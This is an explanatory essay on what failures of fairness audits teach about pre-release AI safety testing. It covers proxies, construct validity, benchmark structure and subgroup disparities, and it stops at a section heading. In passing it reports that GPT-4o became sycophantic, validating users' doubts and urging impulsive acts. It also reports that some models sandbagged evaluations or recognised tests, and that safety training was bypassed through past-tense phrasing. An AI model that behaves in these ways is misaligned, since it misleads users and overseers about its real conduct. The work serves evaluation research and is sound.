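# What the failures of algorithmic fairness audits teach about testing AI models for safety before release

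## What disparity audits and AI safety evaluations measure, and what they have in common

A disparity audit tests whether an automated system's decisions or mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. The system might rank job applicants, flag benefit claims for investigation or estimate how sick a patient is. Disparity audits are also called bias audits or fairness audits in laws and news reports. A behavioral safety evaluation gives an AI model inputs or tasks and scores what the model does, to judge whether it is safe to release or keep in use. Developers run these evaluations on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can do many different tasks.

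Disparity auditors and AI safety evaluators both observe a system under test conditions and infer how it will behave with real people. Auditors have done this often enough to leave a record, and some of the systems they passed went on to do harm. Anyone who designs or judges safety evaluations can learn from the auditors' mistakes if the two kinds of test are alike in the ways that matter, but they differ in some of those ways.

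### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool picks 50 of the men and 40 of the women for an interview. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool picks: 50% for the men, 40% for the women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. For the women it is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

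Under a US rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat it as a sign of adverse impact when the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Adverse impact means that a hiring practice works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. In this example, the women's rate of 40 out of 100 is exactly four-fifths of the men's rate, so it does not fall below the threshold, but 39 out of 100 would.

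The best-documented legal requirement for disparity audits is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). It bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The audits published under the law are now a body of evidence themselves. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) summarizes employers' duties as making sure a bias audit was done and giving the required notices. A low impact ratio does not by itself violate this law, though a rejected candidate can still sue under other laws.

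The city's rule has auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Its worked example, with about 2,500 imaginary applicants, shows why the combined ratios matter. Women have a ratio of 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84. But when applicants are split by both traits, one group, Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below four-fifths, at 0.789. That group has only 17 applicants, of whom the tool picked 7, and if it had picked one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. For tools that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

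The four-fifths rule is part of the decades-old Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, plans to propose rescinding the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda would also end the annual EEO-1 report, from which New York takes its list of groups. New York's impact ratio would remain either way, because the city defines it in its own rule.

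Selection rates leave out whether the tool was right. For that, an auditor needs to know what was true of each person, and sorts the results into a table with four cells, known as a confusion matrix. Here it is for a tool that flags benefit claims as possible fraud:

| | The claim was fraudulent | The claim was honest |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flagged it | True positive | False positive |
| The tool did not flag it | False negative | True negative |

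The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the tool flagged anyway, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. An auditor can compare this rate across groups, and the result can be quite different from a comparison of selection rates. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims and a tool flags 100 from each, so the impact ratio is 1. The first group filed 900 honest claims, of which the tool wrongly flagged 20, while the second filed 980 honest claims, of which it wrongly flagged 85. The false positive rates are then 2.2% and 8.7%. An honest person in the second group is nearly four times as likely to face an investigation, a disparity that the impact ratio does not show.

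Auditors of hiring tools can often measure only selection rates, because nobody finds out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. In other areas, auditors have many metrics to choose from. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a critical essay from ICLR Blogposts, counts dozens. In the usual audit it describes, a company hires a firm, the firm tests the system against some selection of metrics and writes a report, and the system goes into use or stays in use.

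### How evaluators test a general-purpose model

In a behavioral safety evaluation, evaluators run a model on a set of prompts or simulated tasks, such as finishing a job on a mock office computer. A grader then marks what the model did against written criteria. The grader may be a human expert, a short program that checks for a particular result, or another AI model. Evaluators combine the marks into a score. If the model complies with 10 of 500 requests for help with a scam, its compliance rate is 2%, and somebody has to decide whether that is low enough.

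Companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that draws on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report distinguishes fixed tests of this kind, which include the standardized sets known as benchmarks, from red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. Red teams can find failures that no fixed list contains, but their results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get, and a risk may still exist when a red team finds nothing.

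*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce large changes in the score, so evaluators need several versions of each prompt. It also recommends testing the whole product as well as the underlying model, because developers add filters and other safeguards, and testing with both ordinary users and attackers in mind. Governments started later. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026, and no standard in this field has lasted as long as the four-fifths rule.

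Evaluators may want to answer any of three questions, and a score that lets them answer one can be nearly useless for the others.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit a flaw in a company's network. Evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of the model. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt or more computing time might have produced a success. Bengio and colleagues note how hard it is to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given thing.

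Researchers call a model's tendency to misbehave its propensity. A model that is able to deceive its user may almost never do so, or may do so whenever a task gets difficult. To measure propensity, evaluators have to create situations in which the model can misbehave, and perhaps has a reason to, without asking it to.

How often a model misbehaves in use depends on both the model and what people ask it to do. In the scam example, if one real conversation in 10,000 contains a scam request and the model complies with 2% of them, it would help with a scam in one conversation out of 500,000. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, that is 100 conversations a day. If scam requests are ten times as common as the developer thinks, the number rises to 1,000, even though the model's test score would be the same.

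A disparity audit comes closest to answering the question of frequency. An impact ratio compares rates among actual applicants, or among a sample used in their place. An audit has no real counterpart to the question about capability, because nobody needs to know whether a résumé screener could discriminate if an expert tried hard enough to make it do so.

### From a test result to a claim about use

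Disparity audits and AI safety evaluations have the same structure. In both, someone chooses an outcome, measures it on chosen inputs in one setting on one date, and offers the result as support for a claim about the system in use.

| Choice | Disparity audit | Behavioral safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Who gets an interview, or who comes under false suspicion | Whether the model complies with a harmful request or breaks a rule during a task |
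| Inputs | Past applicants or a test sample | A set of prompts or simulated tasks |
| Setting | The tool's output alone, or the output together with the staff who act on it | The model alone, or the product with its filters and tools |
| Date | One version of the tool and one pool of applicants | One version of the model, often just before release |

The claim can fail at any of the four choices. The outcome may be a convenient substitute for the harm that people care about. The inputs may leave out the people or requests for which the system works badly, or include so few that the average hides the problem. The setting may lack something that changes behavior, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare-fraud model on live applications. And a correct result may become wrong within months because the developer has updated the system or because different people now use it in different ways.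 Careful work on three of the choices does not make up for a mistake on the fourth.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring tool complies with the law, and gives it up only when the evidence against it crosses a threshold. The threshold determines how often the auditor will condemn a sound system and how often the auditor will clear a harmful one, so an audit has its own confusion matrix. Cen and Alur compare the presumption to a legal one, where the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it.

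The same point applies to release decisions. When a weak test finds no problems, a developer who presumes the model safe until a test shows otherwise can release it on schedule. A developer who presumes it unsafe cannot clear it on the same result, and someone has to build a better test.

### Where the two tests differ

An audit usually covers one decision and a set of groups named in law. Under Local Law 144, the decision is whether a candidate advances in hiring or promotion, and the groups come from a federal form. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and before release no one has a list of its users or what they will type, so an evaluator who wants a representative sample of inputs has to decide what the sample should represent.

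Fairness researchers disagree about a great deal, but they broadly agree that what counts as fair depends on the context, and a general-purpose model serves many contexts. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore does not prescribe an outcome that every model must meet, such as a selection rate for one group of at least 80% of another's. Instead, it recommends that companies that supply models study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Companies that build products on the models are closer to the users, so it recommends that they test for fairness where the products are used. In Raman and colleagues' account, harm can arise in the model's output, in the way an organization acts on that output, and in the slow effect of many such decisions on society, and a test of the model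 can detect only the first.

This is the most direct attempt so far to apply fairness work to general-purpose models, but it deals only with fairness. Cen and Alur instead start from a broad definition of an audit, a systematic assessment against criteria set in advance, which covers both bias audits and risk assessments before release. They use Local Law 144 as their case study, but they take the criteria as given and concentrate on how much access an auditor needs. Finding out whether tests for deception or dangerous capabilities fail in the same ways as disparity audits would require evidence from those tests.

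Audits and safety evaluations also differ in the data available to them, which affects how well lessons from one apply to the other. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine what a system has already done, from prospective ones. New York's rule provides for audits on historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. In the rule's example, a vendor pools these records from several employers. The evaluator of an unreleased model has no record of its public use, which makes safety evaluation harder in this respect.

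Disparity audits and safety evaluations also use different kinds of measures. An impact ratio is relative, so a tool that rejects nearly every qualified applicant of every group can score a perfect 1. Safety evaluators mostly want to know the absolute amount of harm, or how much a model adds to what a person could already find with a web search. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering what the model adds for many risks. Few job applicants try to make a screening tool misbehave, but some chatbot users try persistently. Some AI models, unlike résumé screeners, can also distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

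### The evaluation gap

The International AI Safety Report concludes that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate a model's usefulness. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to clean it up before they could use it in a real project. Tests can also miss risks, which is the more serious mistake when deciding whether to release a model.

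No one can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. An evaluator who tested only the present-tense version would have recorded a refusal.

A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. They still did about as well on benchmarks as the models without these faults. Because the researchers made the models warm on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is among released products, but it does show that benchmark scores can stay flat while the behavior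 people care about gets worse. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

Many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A model can learn shortcuts to the right option in multiple-choice questions, and it may have memorized the answers if the questions were in its training data. Some models have performed below their ability during evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. In each case, even a correctly calculated score measures something other than the ability or danger the evaluator set out to measure.

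## Choosing the outcome to measure

The outcomes that matter in audits and evaluations are often hard to measure, such as how much help a patient needs or whether a chatbot left its user better off. Testers instead use a proxy outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for the real one, such as the patient's medical bills or the user's thumbs-up.

### A score that predicted costs correctly

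US health systems run programs that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems rely on algorithms to pick the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

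The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and doctors decided whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Cost seems a sensible proxy for need, since sick people get more care and care costs money. An auditor could then ask whether a given score means the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. If R is the risk score and Y is the outcome, the score is calibrated across race when

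E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The test is whether Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. If the outcome is cost, the algorithm passes. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

If the outcome measured is health, the same algorithm fails on the same patients. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

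Both results can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The average gap was $1,801 per year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same costs and get the same score. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because the gap was in the costs themselves. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including practical barriers such as transport and child care, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

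To see how the fault affected enrollment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm selected too few Black patients given how much sicker they were than white patients, but an auditor who looked only at the impact ratio, which compares selection rates, would have concluded that it favored Black patients. They accounted for about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients.

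Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they could link the scores to a second outcome, the patients' health, which they measured using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. The industry's own comparison of ten leading algorithms judged accuracy by cost, so it could not have revealed the fault.

They then trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients that each one scored highest:

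| The algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identified expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The developer of the original algorithm repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then changed the predicted outcome to a mix of health and cost, which required no new statistical method or input data, and the excess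 fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### An update that users liked

User approval can fail as a proxy in much the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

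OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

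The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

None of the checks measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy results to weigh against the favorable ones. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of this part of its release process. It also admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

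OpenAI decided that a few people's impressions should not outweigh good test results and happy users, and it finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

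*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of the episode, describes a more explicit warning. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the metrics had not captured, and OpenAI followed the metrics.

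OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal in this update and also used them in the A/B test. The hospital algorithm was likewise both trained and tested on cost. If a model is trained to give answers that users approve of, higher approval in the test shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether approval was the right goal.

There is less evidence here than in the hospital case, though. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. It published no figures on how often the model flattered people or what harm this did.

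OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but a person who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for months.

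### Does the test measure what its name says?

Psychologists and other social scientists have long dealt with this problem, because intelligence and political ideology can't be observed directly either. They call a quality like this a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness*, arguing that many of the harms studied in that field come from a mismatch between a construct and the numbers used to measure it.

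They divide construct validity into seven aspects. Here is how each one applies to the hospital score, if its name is taken to be "need for care":

| Aspect | Question | The hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people do tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it leaves out illness that went untreated |
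| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, established measures of the construct? | It would agree with other cost-based scores, which share its fault |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Yes, it picks up access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that were not part of it? | Not equally well, since Black and white patients with equal scores differ in health |
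| Hypothesis validity | Do known facts about the construct show up in the scores? | Only in part, since the known gap in health between Black and white Americans looks too small |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients get less help than equally sick white patients |

Face validity is the easiest kind to satisfy, and Jacobs and Wallach note that most of the flawed measures they discuss have it. They treat validity as a matter of degree that evaluators have to argue for, rather than as pass or fail.

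A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on AI models as graders, associates reliability with random errors and validity with systematic ones. Running a test a thousand times can average out random errors but not systematic ones, so even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid.

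Comparing a measure with similar measures can increase confidence in it even when they all share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who committed none. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, giving a false sense of security. Safety evaluators run the same risk when they check one AI grader against another that has learned to make the same mistakes.

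### What safety benchmarks measure

Many safety benchmarks have names or descriptions that suggest they measure how safe a model is. Two statistical studies from 2026 tested whether the scores behave as if they measured one thing. Both use item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. In its common form, the probability that model m passes item j is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

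where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. "Ability" here only means a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. It then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain the differences among the 134 models with complete scores. If all eight benchmarks measured safety, one factor should explain most of the variation, but the first factor explains 47%, and three together explain 77%.

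The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Benchmarks at one end of refusal strictness, such as HarmBench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard, at the other end, rewards it for answering requests that only look harmful. Models that do well on HarmBench-type benchmarks tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with a correlation of around −0.7.

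This makes an average of the eight misleading. Five of them reward refusing harmful requests and one penalizes refusing harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse ten percentage points more often on all six, and its scores on the other two stay the same. Five scores rise by 10 points and one falls by 10, so the average goes up by

(5 × 10 − 10) / 8 = 5 points

The model looks safer only because it now refuses more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the factors separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

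Their three factors also call for caution. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusals of harmful requests, but neither falls under refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer is grouped with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two that a program grades by searching for set phrases, so the factor they share, "contextual harm", may partly reflect the grading method. The researchers say that the factor names are summaries and that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data.

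Even a single benchmark score can combine measures of different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, which combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of them might plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those four, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so the scores barely distinguished current models.

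The fourth was HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues hid part of the results from 81 models and tried to predict which were passes and which were failures. Their best formula with one ability per model had an error of 0.322, and a formula with three abilities reduced it to 0.258. The three abilities were refusing direct requests, refusing requests inside a longer scenario, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

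Of the 398 HarmBench items analyzed, 100 concern copyright. A developer could therefore raise a model's score considerably by improving only on these items, without making the model any less willing to help with a cyberattack. This also complicates the main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which gives each model a single ability per benchmark.

Neither study tests whether a higher score goes with less harm in use. That requires connecting scores to events outside the test, which benchmark designers seldom do. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers already knew about, 79% mainly report a pass rate, and 68% use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Only 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or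 a social standard. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues describe the typical benchmark as a proxy of a proxy. The designer first turns a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then turns the model's answers into a number. Either step can leave out something important about the original idea. For example, if a developer halves a model's toxicity score, harm to users may not fall by half, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

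A benchmark can define risks carefully and still measure them poorly. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine in detail, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, but its main score is the share of single prompts that a model refuses. That score can miss harm that develops over many messages. For example, a chatbot may agree with someone's delusion for a week without receiving a prompt that it should refuse.

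### Checking a score against a second outcome

The hospital study suggests a check that evaluators can carry out on other systems. Some of the researchers behind it later turned their methods into a guide for health organizations, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). The guide distinguishes an algorithm's actual target, which is what it predicts, from its ideal target, which is what it ought to predict. They report that in their work with dozens of organizations, a wrong target was a far more common cause of bias than poor accuracy on the right one. They also warn that no basic check will reveal a wrong target unless someone has first spelled out the ideal one.

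For a chatbot, that means naming a specific harm before choosing a metric. Two reviewers could read a conversation and mostly agree on whether the model encouraged a person to go ahead with a plan that a qualified adviser would warn against, whereas "sycophancy" is too vague to check.

Next, the evaluator lists everything that might indicate the harm and notes who has already used each item and for what. For the GPT-4o update, the list might include thumbs-up ratings, how often people return, experts' impressions, and reviewers' judgments of real conversations about personal decisions. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing, and return visits or similar measures in testing, which leaves experts' impressions and reviewers' judgments. An outside evaluator needs help with this step, because developers seldom publish their training signals in detail. Obermeyer and colleagues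 could do it only because they had the hospital algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which they describe as a rare opportunity.

The evaluator then compares the new measure across groups that have equal scores on the old one. In the hospital, the groups were Black and white patients. For a chatbot, they can be kinds of conversation or versions of a model. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 conversations about coding and 1,000 about personal decisions from an A/B test, all with a thumbs-up, and gives them to reviewers who can't see the rating. The reviewers find bad advice in 10 of the coding conversations and 80 of the personal ones. A thumbs-up would then be weaker evidence of good advice in personal conversations than in coding ones, and a high average approval rate could hide this, just as equal costs hid differences in health between Black and white patients.

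Reviewers have to compare conversations that received the same approval rating. If they only found that one version of a model gave worse advice than another, the ratings might already reflect that difference. If one version still gives worse advice among conversations with the same rating, the rating can't capture the difference.

The new measure can be imperfect, as long as it doesn't share the old one's fault. A patient's count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who make fewer visits to doctors get fewer diagnoses. This would tend to make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap in health may have been even wider than the study found. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed this gap. The researchers also had to check that the program had not improved the health of the patients with high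 scores, which would have distorted the comparison.

Two sound measures can disagree if they cover different harms. A test for chemical weapons and a test for harassment, for example, can rank models differently. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, point out that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm, so it makes little sense to validate one by its agreement with another. A second outcome can serve as a check on the first only if both concern the same harm.

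### If every measure is a proxy

Every measure is a proxy for something, so a developer could object with some grounds that this asks for the impossible. Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring a person's height involves choices, such as whether to count shoes and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. Health has no single measure, and the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for it. Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice of cost reasonable, since the program was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry made the same choice.

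Some proxies are much better than others. In the hospital study, using chronic conditions instead of total costs raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%, but lowered the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. A health system may or may not accept that trade, but it can't decide unless someone has compared the two measures. Since no measure is perfect, there is reason to use more than one.

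Sometimes people disagree about the construct itself, which more data can't resolve. When journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, the company behind it replied that a high score meant the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses when the two groups have different rates of rearrest. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a dispute about values that was presented as one about statistics. Amsterdam had to make a similar choice among fairness measures for its welfare-fraud model. Safety evaluators make one whenever they decide how many refusals of harmless requests to accept to prevent one harmful answer. They also make it, without saying so, when they combine the two into a single score.

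### Harms with no better measure before release

The better measure already existed for Obermeyer and colleagues. The hospital had recorded diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure for ordinary medical reasons, and the researchers only had to link them to the scores. Evaluators of AI models often lack such a measure, because an unreleased chatbot has no comparable records.

Relying on proxies is a more serious problem for some harms than for others. When an AI agent deletes files that its user told it to keep, the evaluator can observe the harm directly in a simulated task and hardly needs a proxy. Bad advice is harder to measure, but reviewers can judge it in an A/B test, and researchers can run trials with volunteers, as they have with people who use chatbots for medical questions. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, which is longer than most developers will delay a release.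 Evaluators cannot check a test for help with biological weapons against the number of attacks that follow. For harms like that, they can only compare proxies with each other, and the proxies may all miss the same thing.

When no variable matches the ideal target, the playbook advises collecting new data and, if the algorithm can't be fixed, suspending or stopping its use. For a chatbot, collecting new data could mean a limited release to volunteers who agree to let researchers follow up with them. OpenAI's planned early testing phase could serve this purpose if OpenAI asked testers about more than whether they liked the model. Until such data exist, the judgment of people who have spent time with the model may be the only second outcome available. OpenAI had that judgment in April 2025 but gave it less weight than the ratings that it could have used it to correct.

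## Choosing the inputs: small groups of people and rare kinds of prompt

A test designed to measure the right harm can still miss it, because the result depends on which people or prompts the tester includes. An average over everyone can look good even when the system works badly for a small group, and a sample can leave that group out.

### Fair by race and fair by sex

A subgroup is a part of the people or inputs that several traits pick out together, such as older women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a simple example of how averages can hide one. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the screening tool picks every Black man, every white woman and nobody else:

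| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The tool never picks a Black woman or a white man for an interview. But it picks half of the men and half of the women, and half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so its impact ratios by sex and by race are both 1. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

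Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found a real case in three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They tested it on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates in the spring of 2017:

| Company | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
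|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by sex or by skin type alone reveals part of the problem, but the error rate for darker-skinned women is much higher than either split suggests. In *Gender Shades*, these women appeared in 21.3% of the photographs but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

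The average also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, an older set of test photographs, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's software had made errors at the same rates on that mix of people, its average error would have been

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

That is about a third of the 6.3% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured, with no change to the software.

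Within seven months of the audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the improvement.

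### More groups than anyone can check

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* requires auditors of hiring tools to combine two sexes with seven racial and ethnic categories, which makes 14 groups. If an auditor also split applicants by whether they are over 40 and whether they have a disability, there would be 56 groups. The rule's worked example has 2,571 applicants, so each group would have about 46 people on average. Each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups, so ten such traits make 1,024 groups and twenty make more than a million.

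Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group without checking every group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in the theory of machine learning. If a tool treats some group differently, knowing whether a person belongs to that group helps to predict the tool's decision, so finding the group amounts to finding a rule that predicts decisions from people's protected traits better than guessing does. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always do this in a reasonable time, even when the groups are simple combinations such as women over 60 who were born abroad.

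The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for badly treated groups in a dataset about communities and crime that had 18 protected traits. But when a search like this finds no badly treated group, the auditor can't be sure that none exists.

Auditors also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any tool that makes mistakes would fail, because someone could look at the results and define a group as the people the tool got wrong. Auditors therefore have to decide beforehand which groups, or which kinds of combinations of traits, they will consider.

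### Seventeen applicants

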